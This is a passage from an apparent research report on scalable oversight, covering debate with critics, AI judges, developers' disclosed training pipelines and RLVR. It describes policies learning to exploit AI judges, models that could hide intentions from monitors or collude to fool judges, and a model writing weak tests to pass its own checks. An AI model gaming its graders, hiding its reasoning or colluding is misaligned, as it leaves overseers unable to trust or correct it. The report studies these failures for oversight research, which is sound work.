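The policy's accuracy can rise even as the judge's falls, because the policy learns from the difference between how often the judge accepts correct and wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a harsh critic reduces these figures to 40 and 5 percent. If 70 percent of the answers are correct, the judge's accuracy falls from 84 to 56.5 percent. Correct answers are still 35 percentage points more likely to be accepted than wrong ones, down from 60, so the policy still learns to be correct, but from a weaker signal. If the critic kept improving until the judge rejected everything, the signal would disappear.

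### Does the critic have to learn too?

A developer who uses something like CriticGPT would probably train it once and leave it unchanged while the policy learns. That is cheaper and simpler than training both together, but the policy might learn to get past a fixed critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a fixed critic did no better than plain RLAIF, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the policy.

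Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, came to a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould and colleagues, 2026). Its researchers imitated training by selection. They sampled 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. They then calculated what would happen if the policy drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If k is a solution's rank from the bottom among N solutions, its chance of selection is

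(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2 percent chance of being selected when n is 1 and an 18 percent chance when n is 10, so a larger n stands in for more training. The same method can strengthen the critic by favoring the critiques that lower the policy's score most.

On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this, and on formal mathematical proofs it also reduced the judge's mistaken approval. Strengthening the critic made essentially no further difference. Letting the policy reply helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on proofs, where giving the policy more tokens to think worked better than debate.

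Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that the method cannot reveal a tactic that a model learns on some questions and applies to others, because it selects among answers to one question at a time. That kind of exploitation became almost universal under plain RLAIF at Google DeepMind. The main analysis also covered only 28 questions, and the judge had to give its verdict without reasoning. A fixed critic may thus be enough to resist selection but not prolonged training. The question remains open because the contrary evidence comes from preliminary runs.

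Even a critic that isn't being trained helps only if the judge can use its criticism. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of the models. They compared debate, in which a critic was free to agree with the stronger model's answer, with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer and there is no critic. Debate improved the judge in three pairs by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. It had no effect in the other two.

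In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge checked less itself when a critic was present. With one pair of OpenAI's open models, the judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16 to 31 percent under debate. Human raters who see an AI's verdict rely on it too much in a similar way.

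*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later added mathematics problems and described the requirement as a minimum level of capability in the judge. A weaker judge therefore doesn't always gain more from debate. The judge that gained most from an extra reply at Google DeepMind was a capable model with little room to reason, whereas the judges in the unsuccessful pairs gained nothing from any number of rounds.

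When debate did help, most of the benefit came from a single critique. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected stayed about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider reducing wrong acceptances more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the policy for a mistake, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. They also caution that better labels may not produce a better policy.

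### Changes that made the judge easier to exploit

Kenton and colleagues tried two changes to plain RLAIF, and both made it worse. In one, they showed the judge two solutions and asked it to pick the better one, hoping that a correct solution would expose the faults in a wrong one. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. The experiment was preliminary and the judge was an AI model, but the result suggests that RLHF may have the same problem, since it usually relies on the same kind of comparison.

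The other change asked the policy to divide its solution into short, numbered steps that the judge could check one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that the format left the policy less capacity to solve the problem. The setup differs from IDA, where separate copies of a model work on the pieces, but the result suggests that dividing an answer into checkable steps does not by itself make a judge hard to fool.

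They also trained a critic with the correct answers. When its task was to classify a fixed model's solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do this well. When its reward depended on persuading the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change. A critic may therefore be able to identify wrong answers and still fail to produce a useful training signal.

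### Stopping to correct the reward

A developer can also let training exploit the judge a little, then correct the judge before the damage grows. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this for work that experts can judge well but only in small amounts. One version of their method has four steps:

1. Train the policy against a cheap reward model.
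2. Regularly ask an expert to assess a small sample of the policy's outputs, and stop when the expert's scores begin to fall.
3. Collect detailed written feedback from the expert on new outputs.
4. Use it to rewrite the reward model's grading instructions, then resume training.

Ye and Benton found it difficult to undo the policy's bad habits once it had learned them, so stopping early matters. In another version, they fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's feedback at fixed intervals, which made it robust enough that the exact timing was not critical.

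A stronger AI model played the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for alignment experiments by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The figures show how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method recovered:

| Training method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap reward model, never corrected | 8% | 39% |
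| Expert feedback added to the grading instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert assessments | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

For short stories, fine-tuning recovered the full improvement with a third as many assessments. For experiment plans, rewriting the instructions did no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. Reward models that learned only from the expert's numerical scores, without the written feedback, were much easier to exploit.

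These savings could make expert feedback affordable. With the 50-fold saving, the short-story task needs about 3,000 assessments, so without it the task would need roughly 150,000. A 20-fold saving would reduce that to 7,500. If a person took 20 minutes to read each story and write detailed feedback, this would take 2,500 hours and cost $150,000 at $60 an hour.

The experiment can't show whether this produces good stories, because the expert both corrected the reward and measured success. If the policy found something that the expert wrongly admired, it would look like progress in the results. Ye and Benton also had to cut off training on the expert's own scores, because the policy's outputs eventually lost their variety. Periodic correction removes errors that the expert can see in the reward model, but the expert's own errors remain. Giving the expert AI-written critiques at each pause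 would combine the two methods and might help with those errors.

### From AI judges to human raters

Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward will find flaws in it, however intelligent the source. Human raters are less fixed than a model because they differ from one another and can stop rewarding a trick once they recognize it. But the reward model in RLHF stays the same until the developer collects new ratings, so it can be exploited too.

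The protection a critic provides in debate training may not extend easily to AI-assisted human feedback. In debate training, the critic responds to every new answer before the judge scores it. In the simplest form of AI-assisted human feedback, the reward model scores new answers without a critic's comments, so nothing points out new kinds of flaws that the policy learns to produce. To catch them, the developer would have to keep the critic running throughout training, or pause often enough for people to rate recent answers with its help.

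People may also respond differently to a critic that has been trained to win. If a critic objects to every answer, its objection alone doesn't tell the rater whether an answer is wrong, so the rater has to check each claim. Raters with little time may not check, and the experiments on fixed answers showed that they readily follow a confident AI. A word limit would at least give them less to read. The effect of such a critic on human raters over a long training run is unknown, because all the critics in these training experiments faced AI judges.

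Mathematics is also a favorable test because it has definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognize on subjective tasks. Even in mathematics, they scored only the final answer, so a policy could receive full credit despite faulty reasoning. Debate also assumes both sides are trying to win. As Kenton and colleagues note, models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge, and their experiments began with models that had no apparent reason to cooperate.

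None of these experiments trained a policy on ratings that people made with AI help. A direct test would train three copies of the same model: one on unaided human ratings, one on human ratings made with a critic's help, and one on the verdicts of an AI judge using the same critic. Each would have the same budget, and experts who took no part in the training would check the answers at regular intervals. Comparing the first two copies would show whether the critic's help still leads to better answers as training continues. Comparing the second and third would show whether the human rater adds enough to justify the cost.

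## What do AI developers say about their training pipelines?

Documents from and about AI developers show that AI systems write some of the training data for frontier models and score some of their answers. The documents are much less clear about whether the people who rate answers also get AI help. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to give raters such help, while Google DeepMind has described it only as research. Developers may have trained models on ratings that people made with AI help without publishing the results.

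### OpenAI's plan to give its raters a critic

In June 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT in the post *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4*. OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate" similar models into its RLHF labeling, which would give "explicit AI assistance" to the people who compare ChatGPT's answers. This would be AI-assisted human feedback in the ordinary training of a frontier model, but at the end of the post OpenAI was still "planning" to put the research into practice.

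OpenAI also listed problems that a working version would have to overcome. It had trained CriticGPT on fairly short answers. CriticGPT looked for errors that it could point to in one place, but real mistakes may be spread across many parts of an answer. Its false alarms sometimes led raters to make labeling mistakes. Some tasks might be too complex for even an expert with AI help to judge.

These problems have probably become more serious since 2024, because OpenAI's models now carry out coding tasks that involve searching files, running programs and changing settings. A rater may therefore have to judge a long series of actions, and a critic built for short answers would need major changes to help.

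OpenAI's main documents on its 2026 flagship model do not make clear what became of the plan. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, but not where the reward comes from. Elsewhere, the card attributes part of Astra's better behavior to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning", but that passage does not identify the graders.

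OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a standard form under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve the model, and that experienced professionals helped produce data representing real-world office work. These professionals may have written tasks, written good answers or rated the model's attempts. The form covers where data comes from but has no field for who gives the reward or what raters see.

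OpenAI may therefore have completed the plan, abandoned it, or replaced the raters with AI graders for much of the work. A promising method can fail to reach production for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, advised outside researchers in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours to consider how much computation, delay and organizational complexity their methods would add. A method that involves many teams is harder to introduce than one that a single team can run. New training data is relatively easy to add, but it sometimes makes the model worse at something unrelated, and the developer then can't use it.

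Shah was speaking from his experience at Google, but OpenAI would probably face similar obstacles. To give raters a critic, a company has to train or choose the critic, change the labeling software, instruct the raters, who may work for outside vendors, and check that the new ratings improve the model. The plan could have stalled at any of these steps even if CriticGPT worked as well as the experiments suggested.

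### Graders that are language models

The evidence that OpenAI uses AI graders is much better. On September 29, 2026, the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarizes them. Under the guidelines, developers should tune their graders to penalize models that exploit the test environment, and automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If a grader can see the reasoning and marks the model down for it, the model may learn to hide its intentions from the systems that monitor it.

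This recommendation makes sense only if automated graders are part of training. It also suggests that some of them are language models, since a program that just runs tests on code would not use the model's reasoning.

*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes the graders in some of OpenAI's recent training as language models that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the reward. The review adds that Anthropic has also accidentally graded its models' reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT) during training. This means both companies have used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), at least in part. These descriptions do not show what share of the reward comes from AI graders, or whether people check a sample of their scores.

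AI systems also contribute to Astra's training by generating some of the data. In the European summary, OpenAI states that it generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and that it also used specialized models, some from other companies. These specialized models can produce examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding and safety. The summary does not include the amount of synthetic data.

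OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The attacker writes malicious instructions like those a model might encounter on a web page, and the model learns to ignore them while completing the user's task. OpenAI reports that on one set of such attacks, the defense's success rate rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with Astra, so about one eighteenth as many attacks got through. GPT-Red exposes weaknesses, as a critic does, but it attacks the model instead of explaining the model's mistakes to a human rater.

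The September guidelines recommend that people still review training datasets, in addition to having AI agents clean them up. A person who removes a badly designed task improves the training signal for every answer to that task. This review checks the quality of the tasks and does not require anyone to compare the model's answers.

### Google DeepMind's work on raters

Google DeepMind has had a Rater Assist Team devoted to AI help for raters. Bridgers and colleagues based their account on the team's work, and the fact-checking experiments described earlier came from the same line of research. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the fact-checking assistant, the speaker calls factuality a case study. People already find it difficult to judge, which leaves room for improvement, and the answers are more objective than judgments of quality. These are good reasons to study factuality, but they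 don't indicate that Google used the assistant to collect training data for its Gemini models.

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) is the most recent overview, covering nearly two years of work by Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team. "Amplified oversight", the company's name for scalable oversight, aims to let weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. Most of the effort went into experiments on debate, which the team had not yet published. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems appeared the following month. The overview also lists published work, including the fact-checking study and prover-estimator debate.

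Elsewhere in the same post, Shah and Farquhar write that the team now focuses more on getting its work into production. Its work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, helped Google build protections against misuse. The team has also helped install monitoring systems on AI agents that Google uses internally, and it works with the Gemini teams on training. Shah and Farquhar mention no production use of amplified oversight. If the research had changed how Google collects ratings for Gemini, this post would have been an obvious place to report it. But another team may be responsible for those ratings, and it could give raters AI help without using any of this research.

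In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded on December 4, 2025, Shah said that "we already use language models quite a lot", giving automatic rating and evaluation as examples. He thought researchers would be substantially less productive without this help, though probably not ten times less. He was speaking for himself, not Google, and he did not specify whether the automatic ratings serve as rewards. Developers can also use such ratings to compare experimental versions of a model. His remark is therefore good evidence that automatic ratings are common, but not that Gemini is trained on them.

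One of the team's methods could create a new need for human ratings. In *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), the overseer rewards each step of a long task when the model takes it, instead of waiting for the final result. Shah's example is a model that has to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model may learn to write weak tests that its program can easily pass, because the reward for passing reinforces every earlier step. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on how useful the overseer expects them to be, so the model gains nothing from making them easy to pass later, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

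Under MONA, the overseer has to predict which steps will turn out well. Shah suggested that debate or other AI assistance could improve the predictions. He guessed that the method might even make current models more capable, though it would require much more human input. He thought frontier developers might plausibly use it once cheating over many steps became a serious problem. MONA would be a natural use for AI-assisted human feedback, but Shah and Farquhar still present it as research.

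### Anthropic and the open-weight developers

Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI is an unreliable guide to how the company trains Claude today. In *Lecture 7* of his 2026 course on post-training, Lambert notes that Anthropic still uses a constitution but has changed its methods substantially since the early Claude models.

The lecture also covers open-weight developers, which release their models' parameters and often publish more about training. Lambert says there was some early debate about whether AI feedback worked well, but it eventually became the default. He estimates that a human comparison costs $1 to $10 or more, while an AI comparison costs less than one cent.

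AI-written answers have largely replaced human ones in supervised fine-tuning, but Lambert reports that leading developers still use human preference data and consider it a substantial competitive advantage. He cautions that some of the advantage may come from realistic prompts or information about users' behavior rather than from the ratings themselves.

He also observes that specialized judges and critics, such as the Prometheus models, are not widely used in documented training recipes. Developers already train frontier models heavily to judge answers, so they rarely need a separate model to do this. His observation makes it less likely that many developers have built their own CriticGPT, but it is weak evidence about AI help in general, because a rater could get a critique from an ordinary frontier model.

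Some developers may instead route each comparison to either a person or a model. Lambert cites research in which the best results came from sending difficult comparisons to people and most of the others to a model.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging answers to a particular prompt. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric includes strict requirements, such as exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, as well as matters of degree, such as how engaging the language is. A language model can write the rubric, for example by following instructions to produce 7 to 20 items with different weights, including negative weights for common mistakes. Training then favors the answers that score best, without a person having to compare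 them.

In some recent open models, another model supplies a signal for every token. Lambert lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among those trained with new forms of distillation from teacher models. In the version called on-policy distillation, the model in training (the student) writes an answer, and a teacher model then scores each token by

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

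If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50 percent and the student gave it 25 percent, the score is 0.69, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 5 percent, the score is −1.61, and training makes it less likely. This method produces hundreds of scores for an answer of a few paragraphs, whereas a human rater gives one verdict on the whole answer and could not provide such detailed feedback at a comparable cost.

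The software company Cursor went further with Composer 2.5, which it built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. During training, a judge, presumably another model, checks Composer's work against a list of common bugs. When it finds one, it inserts a hint, and Composer learns to act without the hint as it would have acted with it. Cursor is therefore using something very like a critic to train a commercial model, but the model learns from the criticism directly, and no human rater decides whether the criticism is right.

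The table below summarizes what these sources show about each developer. "Not disclosed" means that the developer's own document omits the information. "Not established" means that the evidence comes mainly from third-party accounts or an old document and does not show whether raters get AI help today. The developers' full technical reports may contain more detail.

| Developer | Document and date | Who or what gives the reward | AI help for human raters |
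|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CriticGPT announcement, June 2024 | A reward model trained on people's comparisons | Announced |
| OpenAI | Training section of the GPT-6 Astra card and European summary, September 2026 | Not specified there; Redwood Research reports language-model graders in some recent training | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic | Constitutional AI paper, 2022; Redwood Research's review, 2026 | In 2022, a preference model trained on human and AI comparisons; graders in recent training | Not established; none in the 2022 paper |
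| Google DeepMind | Shah and Farquhar, July 2026 | Not specified | Research only |
| Meta | Llama 3 report, 2024, as described in the discussion under Dai's post | Human preference data | Not established |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro report, 2026, as described by Lambert | Teacher models in part of the training | Not established |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 report, 2025, as described by Lambert | Teacher models in part of the training | Not established |
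| Moonshot | Kimi K3, as described in Lambert's textbook | Reinforcement learning for nine specialists, which Moonshot then combined | Not established |
| Ai2 | Tülu 3 report, 2024, as described in Lambert's textbook | Preference data, then programs that check answers | Not established |

No row is graded "stated in use", which would require a developer to confirm that its raters see AI help and that it trains its models on their ratings.

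### Raters who use AI without permission

Raters may also use AI without the developer's approval. In the story that Dai cites, contractors secretly used ChatGPT to write answers for Meta. They worked through Scale, a data company whose business depended on supplying human work. Raters who compare answers could secretly use a chatbot too.

The effect on the training signal depends on how the rater uses the chatbot. A rater who asks it for possible errors and then checks them is giving AI-assisted human feedback without the developer's knowledge, but one who copies the chatbot's answer is turning RLHF into RLAIF. By Lambert's figures, the developer would then be paying at least a dollar for a judgment it could have bought for less than a cent. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison have an incentive to copy.

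Developers could check for copying by measuring how often raters agree. Two independent raters who are each right 70 percent of the time should agree on 58 percent of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). If both copy the same chatbot, they will agree on nearly all pairs. But skill can also produce high agreement, since two independent raters who are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent. A better test would include some pairs on which popular chatbots are known to choose the wrong answer, and look for raters who consistently make the same mistakes.

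The Scale case shows that contractors sometimes use AI in secret, though not how often. A developer could therefore sincerely state that its raters work unaided and be wrong.

### How much a developer's silence shows

If a developer's document doesn't mention AI help for raters, how much less likely is it that the developer uses it? That depends on how likely the document would be to mention it. Suppose one initially thinks there is an even chance that a developer uses the method, and that a developer that doesn't use it would never claim to. If m is the probability that the document would mention the method if it were in use, the chance of use after finding no mention is

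(1 − m)/(2 − m)

| Chance that the document would mention the method | Chance of use if it does not |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |

For a typical system card, m is probably low. Shah sees system cards as a good way to draw attention to something with the company's name behind it, which is why he included a section on chain-of-thought legibility in one. He prefers to put technical details in separate papers. There is also a substantial delay between using a new evaluation and being ready to publish it. He was talking about safety evaluations, but system cards seem even less likely to describe the labeling process.

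OpenAI's training section also looks like stock text. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini has almost the same wording about teaching models to think before they answer. Readers can't learn much about what changed in training from a paragraph that hardly changes between models. Counting each repetition as new evidence would also be a mistake. If m is 10 percent, two independent documents without any mention would lower the chance of use from 50 to 45 percent. If OpenAI copied the second from the first, the chance would fall only to 47 percent.

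Developers also have commercial reasons not to describe their training pipelines. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI left the scale of its reinforcement learning out of a public report because it was commercially sensitive. Shah points out that companies may want to keep their algorithmic advances from spreading, and Lambert's remark about human preference data suggests the same applies to how developers collect ratings. A developer that found a way to get much better ratings from the same people would have good reason to keep it secret.

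Caution may also play a part at Google. Shah described the company as "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, because it wants to be sure it can continue doing it. This makes its statements about what it does more reliable, but it also means that not mentioning a practice is weaker evidence that the company doesn't use it. The July summary is an exception because it mentions practical uses in several other areas. For that document, m might be closer to 50 percent, so the lack of any mention of practical uses for the team's research on raters is moderate evidence that this research had not reached production.

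Outside assessors may eventually provide better evidence. Shah recommends third-party audits over public commitments, because auditors can study a company in detail without sharing its staff's biases. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for four organizations to assess it from the inside. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team's access will include relevant training data, records of interventions in training and conversations with researchers. Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives.

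These reports may still leave out what raters see. Apollo is asking whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developer, so it may have no reason to describe the labeling software. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

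OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) adds that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. A thorough safety case would probably have to explain what the model was rewarded for and who or what decided this. If OpenAI published those details, they would fill the gap in the system card.

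### Applying the three readings

The evidence confirms the weak reading, that AI contributes somewhere to the training signal. OpenAI states in its summary that earlier models generated training data for Astra, and Redwood Research reports that language models provide part of the reward in some of the company's training. Lambert's survey indicates that the practice is widespread, including among open-weight developers. The evidence for Google DeepMind is less direct, because Shah did not connect automatic rating with rewards, but one confirmed case among frontier models is enough to establish the weak reading.

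The middle reading, that human raters see AI help before they decide, remains unconfirmed. The strongest evidence for it is OpenAI's 2024 announcement. By then OpenAI had trained a critic, tested it on its own contractors and started to integrate it, so it may well have used the critic for at least some ratings. But the announcement described work in progress and doesn't establish that OpenAI trained a frontier model on those ratings, which the reading requires.

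The evidence in this section doesn't refute the middle reading either, and Lambert reports that leading developers still use human ratings. Contractors who secretly consult chatbots may even have made the reading true, but that would not support the argument behind the prediction, because the developers would not have chosen to provide the help.

The prediction also implied that most developers with hard tasks and human raters would use the method. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that any single developer uses it. Google DeepMind had a team working on the problem, good experimental results and a stated interest in using the method in production, but it still described the work as research in 2026. The documented changes in training mostly reduce the need for human ratings by using AI graders, rubrics and teacher models. The prediction could still be true, but only if use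 of the method is common and almost entirely undisclosed.

There is even less evidence for the strong reading, in which each generation's trained helper assists in overseeing the next. Astra learned partly from data generated by three earlier models, so one generation's influence on another is well documented. GPT-Red comes somewhat closer, because it is a trained helper that OpenAI has kept developing from one model to the next. But in neither case is there a human rater between the helper and the reward.

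## Do current training methods amount to iterated amplification without the human?

Reasoning models learn in a cycle that counts as IDA in the broad sense. A model uses a lot of computation on a hard question, developers keep the attempts that succeed, and further training makes the model more likely to succeed on its first try. But a program usually decides which attempts succeeded, and no person decides how to break the question down.

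### DeepSeek-R1 as a cycle of amplification and distillation

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of how it trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps, and a longer report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds details of the data.

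DeepSeek began with reinforcement learning on a base model, without fine-tuning it first. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, reasoning step by step before it gave an answer. In mathematics, a program gave a solution 1 point if its answer matched the known one and 0 if it did not. (Solutions also earned credit for following a set format.) Training then compared each solution with the rest of its group:

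advantage = (reward − group's average reward)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If only one of the 16 solutions is right, its advantage is about 3.9, and each wrong solution gets about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that question.

The amplification comes from making many attempts and having a way to recognize the good ones. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of 16 succeeds with probability

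1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 81 percent when p is 10 percent and 15 percent when p is 1 percent. Training is the distillation step, because it raises p.

The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to start training a second model. AlpacaEval, in the table, uses an AI judge to compare a model's general replies with those of a reference model.

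| Stage | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions from R1-Zero, in a more natural style | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 600,000 reasoning examples selected from the previous stage's output, and 200,000 others | 78.1% | 62.1% |
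| R1 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks, plus reward models for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 of 1,700 steps | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The step from Dev2 to Dev3 is the clearest case of distillation. The model answered each prompt several times, and DeepSeek discarded the wrong answers and trained a model on the rest. This is expert iteration with an answer key instead of the rules of a game.

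This extra training did little for competition mathematics, where the final model scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero. It helped more in other areas, such as programming contests, where the model's rating rose from 1,444 to 2,029.

### Two differences from IDA

In IDA, only the person's decisions define a good answer. DeepSeek-R1's standard of success came mostly from outside the training loop, as AlphaGo Zero's did. An answer key keeps errors from building up over the rounds because it rejects a wrong answer even if every copy of the model would rate it correct. But this requires questions with known answers, and DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

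The other difference is that no person's judgment shapes how the model divides up a problem. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes that models trained with RLVR "learn to break down problem solving into intermediate calculations" on their own (quoted in Willison, 2025). Training reinforces ways of breaking down a problem that tend to lead to correct answers, whether or not a person would have chosen them or could follow them.

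DeepSeek considered this an advantage, since human ways of reasoning might limit what the model discovers. But it is a loss for the safety argument behind IDA. In the transit example, X learns from H's decision about how much disruption a shorter journey is worth, whereas a model trained against an answer key has no such decision to learn from.

People had some influence on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's solutions in a conversational style, a language model imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. But this mainly changed the style of the reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

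The distillation is also less complete than in the 2018 experiments, where X learned to answer without going through the subquestions. Here the model learned to succeed in fewer attempts, but the reasoning in each attempt did not get shorter. R1-Zero's solutions grew longer as training went on, and the mathematics examples used to train Dev3 averaged about 6,100 tokens.

### Does reliance on RLVR show that reasoning has limits?

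Wei Dai has asked what this shift implies about IDA. His impression was that language models, even after training on nearly all human writing, do not reason well enough for iterated amplification to raise their abilities to arbitrary levels, and that AI companies mainly use RLVR for this reason. If so, he wondered whether the fault lay in language models or the way developers train them, or in human reasoning, in which case even HCH would never have worked. He also raised the possibility that no reasoner can improve without limit through iteration alone.

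One reply blamed both a fixable deficiency in language models and a deeper problem with HCH. Reasoning cannot make up for missing evidence, so a tree of people thinking about next month's weather would still lack precise measurements of today's. Even when reasoning could find the answer, it is often much easier to go and look. The reply also pointed out that RLVR already contains much of IDA, since the model takes a long time to work something out and then trains to do it more quickly.

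Another reply agreed, but argued that this works only if the model already has a good sense of which lines of thought are promising. A model can learn that sense from the many checkable examples of mathematics and code on the internet, up to human level and somewhat beyond, but perhaps not much further. A third reply noted that the people in HCH share only written answers, whereas one person who thinks for longer also keeps the intuitions they develop.

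Dai's inference from what companies do is weak, because companies would choose RLVR wherever an answer key exists, even if amplification without one worked. DeepSeek's results also suggest that the model's own reasoning contributed a great deal. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million solutions during training. Marking a solution right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so all the marks together provided less than a megabyte. That is far too little to teach the model mathematics, though it can strengthen useful habits the model already has. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

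Extra reasoning can also help without an answer key. When R1-Zero answered each AIME question 16 times and gave its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. A developer could train the next model on those majority answers and repeat the process, but voting cannot correct a mistake that most attempts share. To test Dai's suspicion, researchers could spend several rounds training one copy of a model on majority answers and another on an answer key. If the first copy stopped improving much earlier, that would show how much the outside evidence from the answer key matters.

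Researchers also dispute whether RLVR gives a model new abilities at all. In 2025, researchers at Tsinghua University gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained with RLVR did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models did better with many. This suggests that RLVR had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried. A training cycle that did only this would eventually run out of new successes to learn from.

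The study used fairly small models, and its measure can hide real progress. A contributor to *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a forum discussion of the study, imagines a task that takes 20 correct steps in a row. If a base model gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts, which is too rarely to be useful even though the model can do the task in theory.

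RLVR could not start from such a task either, because 16 attempts would almost never include a success. The model would first have to improve on shorter tasks. Once it got each step right 95 percent of the time, it would complete all 20 steps in 36 percent of attempts, which is more than enough to learn from. X learned the permutations this way, becoming reliable on low powers before it could learn high ones. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, also argue that RLVR encourages correct reasoning and not only correct answers. For now, it is reasonable to think RLVR can build new skills out of steps a model sometimes gets right, but there is much less reason to think it can do so without limit.

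### Why human raters have a smaller role

The success of RLVR is only one possible reason why human raters now provide less of the training signal. There are at least four explanations, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Many valuable tasks have checkable answers | Progress is fastest on those tasks, and people still rate the others |
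| An AI judge does as well as an assisted person and costs less | Replacing the person does not make the trained model worse in the opinion of experts |
| People now write constitutions, rubrics and critiques for AI judges | AI judges get worse without this material |
| Developers give raters AI help but do not disclose it | Auditors or contractors describe rating software that shows AI comments |

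#### Checkable answers

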